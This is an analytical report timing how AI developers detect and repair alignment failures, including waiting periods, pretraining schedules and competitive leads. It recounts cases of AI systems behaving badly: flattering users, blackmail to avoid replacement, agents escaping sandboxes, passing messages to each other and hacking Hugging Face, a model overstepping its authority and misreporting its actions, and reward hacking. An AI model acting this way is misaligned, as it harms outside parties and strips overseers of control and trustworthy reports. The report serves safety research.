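| Wait | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7.6 hours | 7.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 60 days | 6.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
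| 90 days | 6.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 9 months | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 0.9 hours |

A fixed wait therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. In any of these cases, a 14-day wait would leave researchers with a model whose horizon was at most a tenth shorter than the newest one's. After a nine-month wait, it would be only an eighth to two-fifths as long.

Waiting periods also give researchers time to examine a new model before it influences its successor. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, says that Anthropic's rule allows alignment and security work during the 14 days, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Even if Anthropic draws that line strictly, two weeks is half the time the worked example allowed for diagnosis alone. Sixty to 90 days could cover detection and diagnosis, but hardly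 a fix as well. OpenAI needed about four months even for its goblin problem, which was easy to spot.

Nine months would cover one full attempt in the worked example, which takes up to eight months. The public would also use a model before the company used it for AI research. The AI Futures Project values this because it gives society time to respond. It could also speed up detection, since millions of users try things that no internal test includes.

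However, a waiting period restricts only one use of a model. Employees could still use it for other work during the wait, and it could do harm there if it is misaligned.

### Delaying a training run or a release

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Global News quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The delay allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

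Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Although he thinks this estimate is slightly low, the postponement adds almost no lead time.

Postponing the run may do more for response time, since a fix to the pretraining data that narrowly misses one run has to wait for the next. A six-week delay would let the run include any fix that would otherwise have been up to six weeks late. How much this helps depends on whether such a fix is nearly finished. Better security around the weights does not require such a fix.

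Outsiders cannot check the postponement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but accepts that the date moved. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus gave a narrower purpose for the delay, which was to protect the model's weights from theft.

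Companies have held back releases for longer. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for about four months, from February to June 2026. Such a delay gives a company time to build safeguards against misuse by outsiders. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that it does much less against a failure of alignment unless the company also delays development and its own use of the model. Otherwise its staff can use the unreleased model to build the next one, and the failure point keeps approaching.

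### How much delay rivals allow

The developer's competitive lead limits all these figures, however long a repair takes. Leads between American companies are short. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by withholding Mythos for four months. Häggström reports that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the 60 to 90 days without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The 14-day figure seems to be what Anthropic thinks it can adopt without such guarantees, since Amodei recommends at least four times as much.

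If American companies slowed together, their lead over Chinese developers would limit how long they could do so. The AI Futures Project puts this lead at about four to eight months. ChinaTalk cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand, so ChinaTalk adds two months, for a total of nine.

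The size of that lead depends partly on how much Chinese companies learn from American models. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that compute alone should produce. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

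A joint American slowdown might therefore last longer than the measured gap suggests, because the followers would have fewer new models to learn from. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data harvested for distillation by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI reports a similarly large drop in successful attempts to recover hidden reasoning. If these defences hold, the real gap should widen towards 13 months. ChinaTalk doubts that they will hold fully, because resellers offer access through foreign accounts, and users can still see the actions a model takes when it writes software even if its reasoning is hidden.

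Slowing down by halving compute would also give up only about a quarter of the lead that compute provides. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, halving it removes one of four doublings and leaves an advantage worth just under 10 months. A severe cut would give up much more. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on openly published safety research. It assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the companies would effectively have 10% for capability work. If Chinese companies spent all their compute on capability work, the 16-fold advantage would shrink to 1.6-fold, worth about two months. The group responds that American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

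Greenblatt's plans for misalignment risk start from the lead that a government or company might have and fit the safety work within it, so they also don't establish how much time that work needs. In the worked example, a developer could not complete one attempt in two months, the short end of Plan C. It could complete one in nine months, and two in a joint American slowdown of about a year. Amodei's second year would exceed most of these estimates of the American lead, and Lifland's many years would exceed all of them. The AI Futures Project thinks that only an international agreement could provide that much time, possibly decades.

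Theft could also erase a lead. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a hostile state, so China could obtain a dangerous capability soon after an American company develops it. The developer would then lose the months it had planned to spend on repairs. The group therefore thinks that slowing capability work while quickly improving security might even lengthen the lead at the capability levels where it matters most.

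## How long has it taken to find a problem and fix it?

People chose the waiting periods and buffers described so far largely without measuring how long repairs take, but developers have published enough dates to time their responses to several real problems. The quickest repair took five days from launch, and the oldest problem is still open after more than a year and a half. Much of the difference depends on the kind of repair, since returning to an earlier version takes days and retraining a behaviour takes months. Some problems come back in new models despite repeated patches.

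In the table, the first sign is the earliest event that the company later recognised as part of the problem, even if nobody noticed it at the time. Detection is when someone at the company noticed the problem. The last date is when the company says it introduced a fix, whether or not the fix worked.

| Case | First sign | Detection | Fix or containment | First sign to fix | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
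| Flattering GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts before the launch on 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Rollback complete about 29 April | Over 5 days | None from this update |
| Goblins in GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | About 4 months | GPT-5.5 |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's tests | Before May 2025 | By May 2025 | October 2025 | At least 5 months | None on the same test |
| OpenAI agents escaping test environments | 20 April 2026 | 26 May (one team); alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | First fix by 6 July; containment on 20 July | 77 days to first fix, 91 to containment | 8 July and 20 September |
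| Escape by an OpenAI research model | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | Run stopped the same day; training resumed on 1 October | 11 days | Too recent to judge |
| Claude models breaking into outside systems | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | Tests halted by 31 August | Up to 5 months | Too recent to judge |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority | By 28 September 2026 | Internal tests before release | Release shelved | Open | Not applicable |
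| Reward hacking | Before 2025 | Many times | Partial fixes | Open | All current leading models |

### Undoing a change

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Staff monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and having so many probably helped the problem show up quickly.

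OpenAI restored the old version before it understood the cause, which it could do because a rollback does not require a diagnosis. On 2 May, eight days after the release began, it published an explanation that it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

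The five days do not include a warning that came before the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had research under way on related problems but no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. If it had trusted its testers, it could have avoided the problem.

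A rollback requires a good earlier version, which existed here because the fault came from a single update. But if chain-of-thought monitoring stops working because models have become better at reasoning without writing anything down, the last version that developers can monitor is also a weaker model. Going back would mean giving up the added capability, so the developer would have a strong commercial reason to look for another fix.

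### Retraining a behaviour

When the fault is a habit the model learned in training, the developer has to find the cause and train again, which took OpenAI about four months with the goblins.

The best-known case at Anthropic took a little longer. In May 2025 the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, described a test that took place in a fictional company. The model read in emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on Anthropic's test for such behaviour.

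Just under five months passed between the two releases. The full response probably took longer, because earlier models also resorted to blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, according to the system card. A perfect score shows only that the behaviour is gone from that test.

The times in these two cases are close to the five months that the earlier worked example allowed between noticing a problem and deploying a fix. Two cases are weak evidence, and both were favourable to the developer. The goblins had a single main cause that researchers could trace, and blackmail is easy to recognise in a transcript. A fault that is hard to recognise would presumably take longer.

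OpenAI found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release but had no quick remedy, so it shelved the model. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, and confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately.

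Some of these results were worse than those of earlier models. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date, and had especially emphasized that it stayed within its authority. The planned update to Astra did worse at this. Jain described a trade-off, since OpenAI was also trying to stop the model giving up on difficult tasks, and a more persistent model may be more inclined to go beyond what its user allowed. Progress on an alignment problem can therefore reverse within a month when developers train for something else.

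Shelving the model kept the fault away from customers but did not repair it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions. That avoids a new pretraining run, so if the fault lies in post-training, the repair should be fast compared with other retraining.

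### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most precisely dated case, because OpenAI reconstructed it from its logs. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, meaning that they used software tools over many steps, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks as intended, and some broke into Hugging Face to find them. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

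| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents use a shared internal server in an unexpected way | 0 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents | 22 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team notices | 36 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 68 |
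| 5–6 July | The server has failed; responders find that agents had taken control of it and repair it | 76–77 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 78 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 79 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 82–84 |
| 19 July | Another alert; responders begin stopping the evaluation | 90 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containment | 91 |
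| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 96 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy from the same model family | 100 |

In this case, deciding whether a warning mattered, a step missing from the worked example, took longer than the first repair. About 40 days passed between the internal team's observation in late May and the repairs of early July. Responders to the June alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. They could have stopped the run then, two weeks before the attack began. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, and that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

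OpenAI repaired the server within about two days of its failure, but agents regained internet access no more than a day after evaluations resumed. Responders had mainly fixed the server's weaknesses, and the agents still had the habits that had led them to look for a way out. OpenAI had trained some of those agents while the improvised message board and the internet access were available. It later found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Training continued while the response was delayed, and could reinforce the behaviour.

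The second round of detection was also slow. Agents had access for eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI reported that most of the model family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another, little-used copy six days later. Plans to contain a dangerous model by switching it off should allow time to find every copy.

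Part of the remedy already existed. OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer already used in OpenAI's products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI had left these protections out of the original test to measure the models' full ability. In cases like this, the response time is mostly spent realising that an existing safeguard should also cover the company's own tests.

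### The pauses and the second escape

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It did so because of the attack and because it had separately found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, 39 days after linking its agents to the attack.

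During that time engineers isolated the training environments more strictly. They also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Monitoring had previously focused on the company's internal use of models and its largest training runs, and did not cover every run. OpenAI estimates that the extended monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to research probably cost it more.

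Under its new monitoring, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

On 1 September OpenAI published evidence that the behaviour had improved. It had turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into honeypots to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The result came 43 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, but that is not how long the fix took, because OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment work, some of which changed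 its pretraining. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its own simulations, so the improvement may depend on the test.

The next escape came on 20 September, 23 days after the large run had restarted. A research model in training got limited access to the internet and used a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, down from eleven and a half days in July. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI had classed the alert among the most serious, its own rule would have required a stop about two hours sooner.

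OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it used its strongest models to attack its own defences, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the attacking agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, and that OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October. This check was missing in July, when evaluations resumed a day after the repairs and the agents being evaluated found the remaining weakness.

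Outsiders have only partly confirmed the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

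The pauses of two weeks and 11 days were about as long as the 14-day wait that Anthropic later adopted. During both, OpenAI mostly strengthened containment and monitoring, which are outside the model. The pauses are therefore a poor guide to how long a developer would need to stop to change what its models try to do.

### Anthropic's halted tests

Anthropic had a similar problem over the same months. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported models escaping from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations'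 systems during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

That is three to four months from the earliest incident to disclosure. Detection took less time, because Anthropic must have noticed the problem before publishing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic maintained it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 31 August, it had announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can stop the tests and training tasks that cause trouble while continuing to develop the model.

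In the same summer, both companies found that tests meant to measure a danger had themselves caused harm. A developer that responds by halting those tests is less able to detect the next precursor, so a long halt delays the detection of other problems.

### Reward hacking

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it as its designers intended. Reward hacking is the clearest example of a problem that has persisted through many rounds of fixes. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests it was given without solving the general problem. Three months later, the company released its Claude 4 models and reported that they took such shortcuts 65% less often on tasks prone to them. Going by those dates, that round of retraining took three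 months.

Nineteen months after the Claude 3.7 report, reward hacking was still a leading explanation for serious incidents. OpenAI says that it first studied the problem a decade earlier and that all current leading models have it. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that others still get through as it builds more complex training tasks and more capable models. Each patch may be quick, but new hacks have kept pace with the patches.

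Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as cheating. OpenAI notes that users often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, so punishing all shortcuts would make the model less useful. It also describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but found a way to copy the original. The agent received a high reward for this, which made it more likely to cheat again, and the behaviour grew until someone found the loophole.

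How long a problem like this takes to fix depends on what counts as a fix. Blocking one loophole may take hours, but making a model that does not look for loopholes has taken longer than the whole period covered by the table, and no developer has reported success across all tasks. If an alignment method fails because of a single defect, the goblin and blackmail cases suggest that one attempt at a fix takes four or five months. If it fails because of something as general as reward hacking, we can't estimate the response time from the published record, because it contains no completed fix.

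### Which cases are missing

Developers can report only the problems they have noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose two faults begin at the start of each month for two years, one that people notice after a month and one that they notice after 18 months. After two years, the developer knows of 24 faults of the first kind and only seven of the second. The average delay among the known faults is 4.8 months, but the true average is 9.5 months. A fault that nobody ever notices would not enter the calculation.

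Companies also do not publish everything they notice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in September that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had just found about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but few of those organisations appear in any public account.

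There is also some bias in the other direction, toward slow repairs. Companies patch many small faults without writing about them, probably faster than they fix the ones that lead to a long report. The cases that become public tend to be serious or embarrassing, and some are unusually hard to fix.

The date of the first sign depends on how thoroughly somebody looked for it. OpenAI reviewed millions of records after the attack and traced the first sign back to April. If it had relied on the July alerts alone, the interval would have looked like days instead of three months. Nobody has published a comparable reconstruction for the GPT-4o update, whose first sign may have come before the testers' doubts. The OpenAI dates also come almost entirely from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood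 Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent review did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings.

For iterative alignment, the most important distinction is whether a fault has already done damage or is only predicted to. Most of the cases above involved visible faults, where users complained, a server failed or another company announced that it had been attacked. A precursor, such as a model starting to solve moderately hard problems without written reasoning, would harm nobody at first, so staff who wanted to delay a release because of it would have to base their case on a forecast.

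OpenAI received both kinds of signal about the same problem, so its response times can be compared. The first repair came about 40 days after the internal team's observation in May, and a server failure prompted it. The alert of 19 July led staff to begin stopping the evaluation that day. The comparison is rough because by July responders had already seen agents take over a server and had more reason to worry. The GPT-4o case follows the same pattern. OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts before launch, then acted within a day once the fault was obvious in use.

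People disagree about whether this is a weakness of learning from experience or of the companies doing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints an exchange about iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models step by step to learn from their use. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replies that it has been a massive success, and that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage objects to releasing models with flaws the developer already knows about, because this speeds up shipping but not learning.

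The dated cases give some support to both. OpenAI learned how its agents behave as a group from an accident in testing, and might not have learned this any other way. But by 27 June it already knew enough to stop the run.

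## How often do new models arrive, and how long do they take to train?

OpenAI took about four months to find and remove the source of its goblin problem, and released three more models in that time. New versions come out every month or two, but the pretraining runs they are built on take far longer. How soon a fix can take effect depends on whether it requires a new pretraining run.

### Release dates

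OpenAI numbers its main models in order, which makes its releases fairly easy to follow.

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | By March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Between March and September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 22 November 2026 |

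The date for GPT-5.2 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which places it two months before Anthropic's February release of Claude Opus 4.6. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra is the least certain. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) charts it separately from an internal OpenAI model, so it had probably reached users by then.

Without the shelved model, that makes eight releases in about a year, or one every seven and a half weeks on average. The dates in the middle of the list are too vague for an exact median. Of the seven intervals between releases, two were about a month or less and one was about two months. Three more fell between March and September, so at least one of those was about two months or less. At least four of the seven were therefore about two months or less, which puts the median between one and two months.

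Anthropic's release interval is harder to measure because it sells several lines of models at once. It released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos in June and Opus 5.5 in September, and by 23 November Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* listed Fable 5.2 among the current launches. These releases are two to four months apart, but other Claude models came out in between.

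New models arrive much more often if every variant is counted. NDTV reports that in September 2026 the major American companies released at least 10 to 12 models, variants and reasoning tiers, and ten Chinese companies released 16 models. Many of these are small changes to an existing model, so the count is a poor guide to how fast the most capable models improve.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, is a better measure of which model leads. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. This is close to OpenAI's own average, although the two figures measure different things. With the lead changing this often, the first model to reach a failure point could easily belong to a different company from the one that noticed the precursor. If a company repairs its own models,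 the repair won't help the next leader's models unless the company shares it.

### Why a release is not a generation

Outsiders usually cannot tell from a version number whether a model uses a new base model. In 2025, AiNews reported OpenAI's view that model updates were becoming more frequent and less reliant on major new training runs. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show the extent of this change.

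*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. Because the scores are for base models, they mostly leave out what post-training adds. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it.

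thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The models became far more useful in that time, almost entirely through post-training and the move to models that reason before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The base models began to improve again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

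A new fault in a model is more likely to come from whichever training stage changed more since the previous model. Since early 2026 more of the change has come from pretraining, so slow repairs may have become more common. The scores alone aren't enough to establish this, because a base model can improve without acquiring any new fault. They are also an imperfect measure of progress. OpenAI admits that the set of test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

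Several releases can also share a base. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for later GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within eight weeks of that report. If it was a retrained version of the shelved model, the retraining was quick, but GPT-6.2 Astra may have had a different base.

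### How often pretraining runs happen

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in OpenAI's data since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Over four years, that averages one new base model about every four months, compared with the six months assumed in the earlier worked example.

The four-month interval is a rough figure. Some of the 13 models may be the same base model after further training, which would make the true interval longer. OpenAI may have left out runs that failed or produced small models, which would make it shorter. The charts show when models came out or when OpenAI evaluated them, not when their training began.

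The runs were probably not evenly spread either. Cotra and Denain find that the scores began to improve about seven times faster in February 2026. The published figures aren't enough to tell how far apart the runs were in 2026, but the interval was under two months if the internal model and every main OpenAI model since February each had its own pretraining run, and longer if several shared a base.

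There is even less evidence for other developers. Microsoft has published a score for one base model, MAI-2, but one score is not enough to calculate the interval between models. thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, but notes that Anthropic may be unable to do so before mid-December because of the legal restrictions that follow a stock-market listing. The only planned start date Anthropic has disclosed is for the run it postponed to January 2027.

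### How long a run lasts

Epoch AI also studied the training times of 38 language models released since 2020. It included models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out and for which it had an estimate of training time. Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate it doubles roughly every two years.

Epoch expects training runs to stop getting longer, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Its median estimate of the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, the largest runs would reach the limit in May 2027, but the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. The same trend implies that the largest runs will take about seven and a half months in December 2026.

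The limit on run length exists because chips and algorithms keep getting better, and a developer is more or less committed to the methods and hardware it has when a run begins. If the model must be finished by a certain date, a longer run leaves more time for computing but has to start earlier, with less efficient technology. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g.

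Epoch estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Together these give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year. The best length for a training run is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's median. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model on the same date by starting later.

Algorithmic progress is the least certain input, and Epoch's range for it is a factor of 2 to 6 per year. The same formula gives a best training run length of about 12 months at the slow end and under six months at the fast end, so faster research should shorten the longest sensible run.

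The argument is weaker if developers can upgrade their chips or algorithms during a run. Epoch thinks they can add new chips partway through with some engineering, so its main analysis leaves out the growth of training budgets. If developers could also switch to better algorithms midway, they would lose less by starting early, and longer runs would be worthwhile. Epoch assumes smooth progress, though it doesn't expect sudden jumps to change the result much.

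Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to find that growth elsewhere. Epoch expects either slower growth after 2027 or a switch to using more chips at once, perhaps across several sites. Using more chips would fit more computation into each month of a run, leaving less time to react to a given gain in capability.

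### When a fault turns up midway

A seven-month training run is longer than the four months OpenAI averages between base models, so some of OpenAI's runs must have overlapped unless they were much shorter than Epoch's trend. By the time researchers find a pretraining fault in a finished model, one or two later runs may already contain it, much as GPT-5.5 already had the goblin habit.

Researchers might instead find the fault while the run is still going. They could abandon the run, change the data for the rest of it, or let it finish and hope to repair the model in post-training. Abandoning a run in its fifth month wastes up to five months of computing, and the corrected run then takes another seven months. A developer will want very good evidence before doing that, and good evidence is hard to get from a half-trained model.

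*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that benchmark tests of an early-stage model may reveal little before fine-tuning, and that extrapolating final capabilities from early snapshots is challenging. Perplexity is available throughout a run, and the Forum suggests using it to spot unexpected jumps. A sudden fall in perplexity might warn evaluators that a model is becoming more capable than they had planned for, but they would still need other means to find out whether it had learned to conceal its mistakes.

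Evaluators can better approximate the final model by post-training a copy of an early checkpoint and testing that. This takes extra work, and the copy may still behave differently.

### From the end of training to release

Capability tests are short compared with training. The Frontier Model Forum divides them into types that need very different amounts of time:

| Assessment | What evaluators do | Time needed |
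|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model they already consider safe | Days |
| Bottleneck | Test for particular skills that now stand between people and serious harm | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer if something needs investigation |
| Threat simulation | Have people or models attempt a long stretch of a realistic attack | No standard figure; too costly to repeat for every model |

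The Forum suggests running threat simulations periodically and applying the results to similar models. These figures date from April 2025 and cover only dangerous capabilities. They leave out tests of a model's alignment and of whether its safeguards work, which matter most when an alignment method is failing.

Two weeks of testing would take up about a quarter of OpenAI's average interval between releases. If the tests found a serious problem at the end, the developer couldn't fix the model on schedule, since building a fix took three months in the worked example. It would have to delay the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or rely on safeguards outside the model. To save time, some developers are exploring testing a snapshot taken shortly before the final version, then using automatic measurements to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds. The Forum says these techniques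 are not yet reliable.

Some earlier testing lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o at different stages of training for several months before its launch in May 2024. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about two other models during a test of that length.

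According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the METR and Redwood researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack at first had only two days on OpenAI's premises, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

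In November 2026 OpenAI announced a longer arrangement in which Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for safety risks, will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI would normally release two new models in that time, so it will probably learn more about its methods than about any one release. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, stresses that OpenAI can withhold information and will choose which staff the assessors speak to. If those limits keep assessors from the right people, diagnosing a fault could take longer.

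Release dates also lag behind progress inside the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the acceleration of AI progress is visible only when unreleased internal models are included. Testing has to catch a misaligned model before internal deployment, which may be months before release.

OpenAI has moved some of its checks into development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, meaning they could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For models with Critical capability, which could open new routes, it required safeguards during development as well. This second requirement became a practical concern in August 2026, once OpenAI had evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

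OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is something like the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that such rigour is hard to achieve for models whose abilities change at each new level.

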